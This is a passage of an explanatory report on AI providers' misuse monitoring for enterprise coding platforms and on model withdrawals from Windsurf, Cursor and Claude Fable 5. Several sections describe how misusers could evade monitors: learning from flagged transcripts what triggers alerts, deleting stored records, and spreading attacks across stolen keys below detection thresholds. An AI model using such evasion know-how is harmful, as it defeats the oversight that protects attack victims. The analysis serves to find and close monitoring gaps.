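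The schedule for EFS on Copilot is tight. The public beta opened on 23 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*), a little over five weeks before the Copilot exemption was due to end. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. It therefore includes services from all three companies that host Claude for Copilot, but GitHub would still have to connect each enterprise's storage to that enterprise's requests. If it cannot do this by January, approved enterprises may lose the models or have to accept retention by Anthropic, unless GitHub and Anthropic extend the exemption.

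Companies must also request access to EFS. On its request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic warns that completing the form does not guarantee access.

PSP raises a similar question for OpenAI's models on Copilot. OpenAI requires customers that use ZDR with PSP to set up storage they control. If GitHub is the customer, it would have to either start storing prompts or arrange for thousands of enterprises to do so. OpenAI's documentation still lists ordinary ZDR as a separate option, so GitHub may be able to keep its current agreement. PSP would then give OpenAI no cross-request detection on Copilot.

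### If the customer is the misuser

A security company might use Claude for illegal break-ins while claiming to test its clients' defences. Under EFS, the company's own staff would receive the Safety Case and review the flagged transcripts. They could tell Anthropic it was a false alarm, then study the transcripts to learn what had triggered the software. After a few rounds, they might know fairly well how to avoid being flagged.

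Because the customer controls the storage, it could also delete records, change them or withdraw the monitoring software's permission to read them. A provider could detect missing records by comparing the number of stored records with the number of requests it had served, and it could refuse further requests if the monitor lost access. These measures don't require access to content, but neither company describes them in its launch announcement.

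Both providers can still act without the customer's agreement. Their real-time classifiers continue to block some requests, and OpenAI can base enforcement on the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic says it may change or withdraw a customer's temporary ZDR in response to misuse. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention, but it has to warn the customer first. A dishonest company would then know when to stop, so Safety Retention would probably reveal more about careless employees than about dishonest employers.

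Eligibility checks provide some protection before any of this happens. The GTG-2002 extortionist could not easily have passed as a large regulated company. As long as Anthropic offers EFS mainly to established businesses and keeps the logs of other Fable users itself, dishonest customers create a fairly small gap in monitoring. The gap would grow if platforms could extend the same privacy to any small company on a business plan.

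### If nobody reads the alert

Suppose a thief uses a company's stolen key on a Friday evening. The monitor detects the misuse and sends an alert at 6 p.m., but the security team doesn't read it until 9 a.m. on Monday. At two requests per second, the thief could send more than 450,000 requests in those 63 hours and finish the attack before the team reads the alert.

Large banks have people on duty all weekend, but a software company with 40 employees may have no security team, and its alerts may go to an administrator who has left the company. When a customer uses a model through GitHub, the alert may also go to GitHub first, which then has to identify the customer, find the right contact and pass the alert on.

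The alert that goes to the provider is a useful backup. Anthropic cannot read the conversations, but it could phone the customer or limit the key. If the metadata includes a case's status, Anthropic could also see that nobody has closed it. A fixed deadline would make this backup more reliable. For example, if the customer did not answer a severe alert within four hours, a provider could suspend the affected key without cutting off the whole company. Neither launch announcement gives such a deadline.

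An unread alert can also delay a provider's incident report to the EU's AI Office. The label "cyber, high severity" does not prove that anyone was harmed, so the provider may need the customer's answer to know whether there is anything to report.

### If the misuse is spread over several customers or providers

A monitor that searches one customer's storage can link that customer's employees, sessions and access keys, but it has no access to other customers' storage. Suppose each customer's monitor opens a case after 20 suspicious requests, and an attacker has stolen keys from five companies. If the attacker sends 12 suspicious requests through each company, the total is 60, three times the threshold, but none of the monitors opens a case.

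This is a realistic concern. Abdullahi mentions a September threat report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, where several agents divided the work and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The report does not show that the attackers used several customers' accounts, but criminals already sell stolen access to AI models, so spreading work across accounts would not be difficult.

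These connections are easier to find when the provider holds the logs, and losing that ability is probably the greatest loss of detection under the new designs. The provider could recover some of it if each customer's monitor sent small warnings before they added up to a full alert. In the example, Anthropic would receive five counts of 12 and could look for other similarities, such as timing or internet addresses. But frequent warnings would reveal more about innocent customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that motivated PSP, but did not state in its announcement whether the system compares accounts belonging to different customers.

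Customer-held data could, however, improve detection of misuse spread across providers. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot freely exchange their customers' prompts, but a bank that uses both could keep both sets of records in its own cloud and search them together. It could notice that an employee had asked Claude to find a weakness and an OpenAI model to write the exploit. The bank would need its own software for this, since PSP and EFS each cover only their own provider's models. GitHub could do the same for Copilot if it stored the prompts, but many customers want it to delete them.

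### What outsiders have verified

Anyone can use public documents to confirm some parts of these systems, including GitHub's exemption, the existence of the EFS beta and OpenAI's right to impose the two fallbacks. But neither launch announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how well the monitoring works.

Customers have tried at least one of the systems, EFS. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it before the public beta, according to Abdullahi, who does not report their results. None of the three is mainly a coding platform. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said EFS gave the bank "exactly what we asked for" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). This is good evidence that a large bank found the design acceptable, but Sharma said it in September, almost three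 months before the public beta, and Wells Fargo had helped design the system.

| Claim | Who can check it | Evidence in the launch material and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in the customer's storage | The customer | Statements by Anthropic and its customers |
| The provider deletes its temporary copies | An auditor with access to the provider's systems | The provider's promise |
| The provider's staff cannot read the text | An auditor; partly the customer, through its key and access logs | The provider's promise |
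| The software detects misuse across requests | Customers or outside testers | No published rates |
| The software raises few false alarms | Customers, for their own traffic | No published rates |

Gogia thought PSP's architecture was entirely feasible and expected verification to be the hard part. The customer's logs can show that the monitoring software read a file, but not what it did with the text, unless the customer also knows which program ran and what it sent out. An independent audit or remote attestation could provide that evidence.

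Detection is easier to test. With the provider's permission, a company could divide a simulated attack into 50 harmless-looking requests, spread them over two weeks and several employee accounts, and measure how long it took to get an alert. It could then repeat the test through Copilot and also check whether the alert reached its own security team or stopped at GitHub.

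## June 2025 to November 2026: suspending models and cutting off platforms

A model provider that cannot monitor a platform, or does not trust the platform's owner, can stop supplying it with models. This is the strongest measure a provider has, and it does not require access to prompts or user records, or the platform's help. Anthropic cut off the code editor Windsurf in June 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would cut off Cursor. Between those dates, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its customers. None of these decisions was based on a public accusation that a platform's users had misused a model.

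### Windsurf and Anthropic's ownership rule

Windsurf offered developers a choice of models, including Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced the company's direct access to Claude, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

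Neither reason concerns safety. The first is easy to understand, because OpenAI would have earned money from Claude and learned how developers used it. The second is less convincing on its own, because Anthropic still had to choose which platforms got less capacity, and it chose the one its main rival was planning to buy. Windsurf's users lost access because of the planned purchase, which later fell through.

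Anthropic already refused to sell in some countries, including China. In September 2025, it formally extended this restriction to companies that, wherever they operated, were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Anthropic argued that governments could force such customers to share data or work with intelligence services, and that their parent companies could use Claude to build competing models.

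The rule is easy to apply to a platform, because Anthropic only has to know who owns it. But it cuts off all the platform's users, wherever they are. If a Chinese group bought 51% of a coding platform in Singapore, a student in Brazil who used the platform would lose access to Claude there too. The rule also depends on customers being honest about who they are. The state-sponsored group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected that same month, presumably did not disclose that it was Chinese when it signed up.

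### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Lutnick cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order, which the Commerce Department based on its export control powers, applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

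Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied with the US order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes.

Anthropic had little alternative at such short notice. To obey the order and keep serving Americans, it would have needed to know every user's citizenship. Even GitHub's account records would not have helped much on Copilot, because an email address and a billing country do not show a user's citizenship.

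The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If the method worked, it would have worked for Americans too, so a ban based on nationality was poorly suited to the risk. The complete shutdown addressed the risk better, but it also took the model away from people who used it for defence. The newsletter *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that US cybersecurity leaders were asking the White House to lift the ban within days. The White House refused a British request for an exception.

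It is unclear how quickly the shutdown reached Copilot and the cloud hosts. Claude's own website listed the model as unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald. GitHub and the hosts' customers should have lost access too, since Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic can immediately switch off a model on its own servers, but it may need Amazon or Google to switch off a copy on theirs.

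Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Opus 4.8 was the natural replacement because it already answered many of the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. The suspension also interrupted Anthropic's new 30-day record of Fable use almost as soon as it began.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would start restoring access the next day (post quoted in Willison, 2026). The suspension had lasted about 18 days.

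### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

Cursor had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when its maker, Anysphere, agreed in June 2026 to sell itself to SpaceX for $60 billion in stock. In February, SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the Grok models. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model with Cursor for several months. Grok 4.5, which the two companies built together, appeared in July, and SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

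Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then, it would keep supplying its existing models but would not add new ones, so Cursor would not get GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release with its highest cyber risk rating.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* bases the decision on the conduct of Musk's other companies. OpenAI said that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. The admission concerned *distillation*, training one model on another's answers, which can give a competitor some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights or training data.

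OpenAI's concern was whether it could trust Cursor's new owner to keep to an agreement. It praised Cursor's team and product and did not accuse Cursor of anything. The post contains no example of a Cursor user misusing a model.

That trust matters because OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large platforms, both to make sure they follow its terms and so that the integration "provides for safety at scale". OpenAI has not published these contracts, but they could cover, for example, identifiers for each user, deadlines for investigating alerts, or limits on storing the model's answers. The platform has to carry out most such promises on its own systems, where OpenAI cannot easily check them, so a contract is a much weaker safeguard when OpenAI expects the partner to break it.

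Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", and that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic. Outsiders cannot verify that figure, and Truell had reason to understate it.

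### The change-of-control clause

Many business contracts have a *change-of-control clause*, which lets one side leave if the other is bought. OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor had one that allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time. OpenAI chose the latest end date the clause permitted, according to Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). That date, 12 November, was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, so the clause probably gave OpenAI 90 days. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Cursor could also choose an earlier end date.

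The clause let OpenAI act without proving that Cursor had broken its contract. Ownership is usually public, but a provider that can see little of what happens on a platform would find a breach hard to prove, because the platform holds most of the evidence.

But the time limit pushed OpenAI to decide early. If it had waited six months to see how SpaceX behaved, it would probably have lost the right to leave on these grounds. By giving notice in August, it could keep that right and continue negotiating.

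When SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor that spring, analysts advised corporate customers to demand change-of-control clauses of their own, according to a summary on daily.dev. They were concerned about whether Cursor would stay neutral between models and what would happen to its zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a clause could let a bank leave Cursor without a penalty if it did not want the new owner to have its source code, but it would not help a bank that wanted to keep both Cursor and OpenAI's models.

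### What happened on 12 November

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, and set no new end date, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news report by Clubic. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept OpenAI's models in the product and added Astra.

Developers therefore kept the models they already had, but they had to wait for Astra, which reached Copilot on 4 September and Grok Build almost three months later.

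The agreement includes stronger protections for how customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms or what the protections consist of.

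SpaceX still owns the editor and develops Grok, so the conflict of interest that OpenAI described in August remains. OpenAI may have obtained safeguards that make SpaceX's behaviour easier to check. The reference to outputs suggests that at least some of the new terms concern distillation. It is less clear whether OpenAI can now see more of what individual developers do with Astra.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to change its mind. Clubic relays several unconfirmed guesses by the technology site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power.

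### What changes when developers bring their own key

If OpenAI had ended the contract, developers could still have used its models in Cursor with their own API keys, contracting directly with OpenAI and paying its standard prices.

| | Through the platform's contract | With the customer's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Who is OpenAI's customer? | The platform | The developer or employer |
| Who pays OpenAI? | The platform | The developer or employer, at standard prices |
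| Which retention terms apply? | Those the platform negotiated | OpenAI's default of up to 30 days of logs, unless it approves an exception |
| Can OpenAI suspend one user? | Usually only with the platform's help | It can suspend the customer's account; an employer may share one key among its staff |
| Which features work? | All those the platform offers | Some features that depend on the platform's own model access may not |

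A personal key would restore much of the oversight OpenAI lacks on third-party platforms. In its commentary *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC also expected direct contracts to improve attribution and enforcement.

The developer would give up some privacy and convenience in exchange. A freelancer could lose the protection of Cursor's retention terms and would be responsible for everything done with the key, even if it were stolen. IDC noted that a personal key does not reproduce Cursor's own model selection, billing and routing. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of the editor's most convenient features depend on models supplied through Cursor.

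Personal keys would do less to prevent distillation, which may have been OpenAI's main worry. The answers would still appear in an editor that SpaceX controls, and Cursor's software could in principle record them. OpenAI could forbid this in its contract with the developer, but SpaceX would not be a party to that contract. Fewer developers would probably have used OpenAI's models this way, though, so SpaceX would have had fewer answers to collect.

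### Safety or competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply platforms that compete with their own coding agents. When either company withdraws a model from one of these platforms for safety reasons, its own coding agent may gain customers.

IDC saw the Cursor decision mainly as a competitive move. It expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex because developers who want OpenAI's models would lose a leading alternative. It also took the commercial risk of distillation seriously, since Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of answers about writing and debugging code that would be valuable training data for Grok.

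IDC also compared Anthropic's treatment of the two editors. Anthropic restricted Windsurf when a rival was about to buy it, but when another rival bought Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor within hours of OpenAI's announcement. IDC thought the difference might reflect Anthropic's need for SpaceX's data centres. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

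However, protecting Codex doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. Copilot also competes with Codex, and OpenAI gave it Astra a day after the first release. Microsoft is a long-standing partner that hosts OpenAI's models, whereas Musk had just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI and planned to appeal, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk* (2026). The difference in treatment fits OpenAI's explanation that it distrusted this owner, but it would also fit a personal feud.

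The safety argument is stronger for Astra than for the older models. OpenAI was willing to leave the older ones on Cursor for another 76 days, so it evidently did not consider them an urgent danger there. Astra was more capable of cyberattacks, and some of its safeguards depend on how a platform connects to the model and whether the platform passes on warnings. A provider could reasonably refuse to supply such a model to a company it did not trust, even if no user had done anything wrong.

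Distillation can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a competitor could copy some of Astra's skills without its refusals or monitoring. But OpenAI did not make that argument in its notice, which focused on broken contracts. On the public evidence, OpenAI was mostly protecting its technology from a competitor it had reason to distrust, and its concern about Astra made a more lenient response harder to justify.

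### What the rules offer developers

A platform's customers have little legal protection when a provider leaves. Since September 2025, European rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), these rules do nothing for customers whose provider leaves them. It is also unsettled whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under the rules.

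Developers on Cursor had 76 days' notice because of a contract they had never seen. Windsurf said it had less than a week, and Fable 5 users had a few hours at most. No regulator appears to have challenged OpenAI's or Anthropic's decision to restrict a coding platform. A minimum notice period would help honest customers, but it would need an exception for emergencies. A provider that finds a serious flaw in a model should not have to keep selling it for two months.

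### How precise is a withdrawal?

Suppose a platform has one million developers and one in 10,000 is using a model for attacks. If the model's provider leaves the platform, it cuts off 100 attackers and 999,900 other people. The attackers can choose a rival's model from the same menu or open an account on another platform, and the original provider can no longer see what they do. Honest companies may take longer to move because they have to test a replacement and get it approved.

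A provider can limit a cutoff to certain users or models. If the platform sends user identifiers, the provider can block only the suspicious users. It can also withhold only its most dangerous model, as OpenAI did when it refused to supply Astra to Cursor but kept the older models there. That restriction applied to honest and dishonest users alike, but honest users lost less than they would have in a full cutoff.

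Withdrawing a model from a platform is a more precise measure when the platform's owner is the one misusing it. If SpaceX were copying OpenAI's answers to train Grok, blocking individual developers would do nothing to stop it, while ending the contract would stop most of the copying. Honest developers would still lose access, but so would the company responsible.

Threatening to leave a platform may be more useful than leaving it. Three months after OpenAI gave notice, it had an agreement with stronger protections and had not cut off any developers. Such a threat is less believable against Copilot, because OpenAI would lose much more by leaving it. On the platform OpenAI had threatened to leave, its models handled a twentieth of the traffic, if Truell's figure is right.
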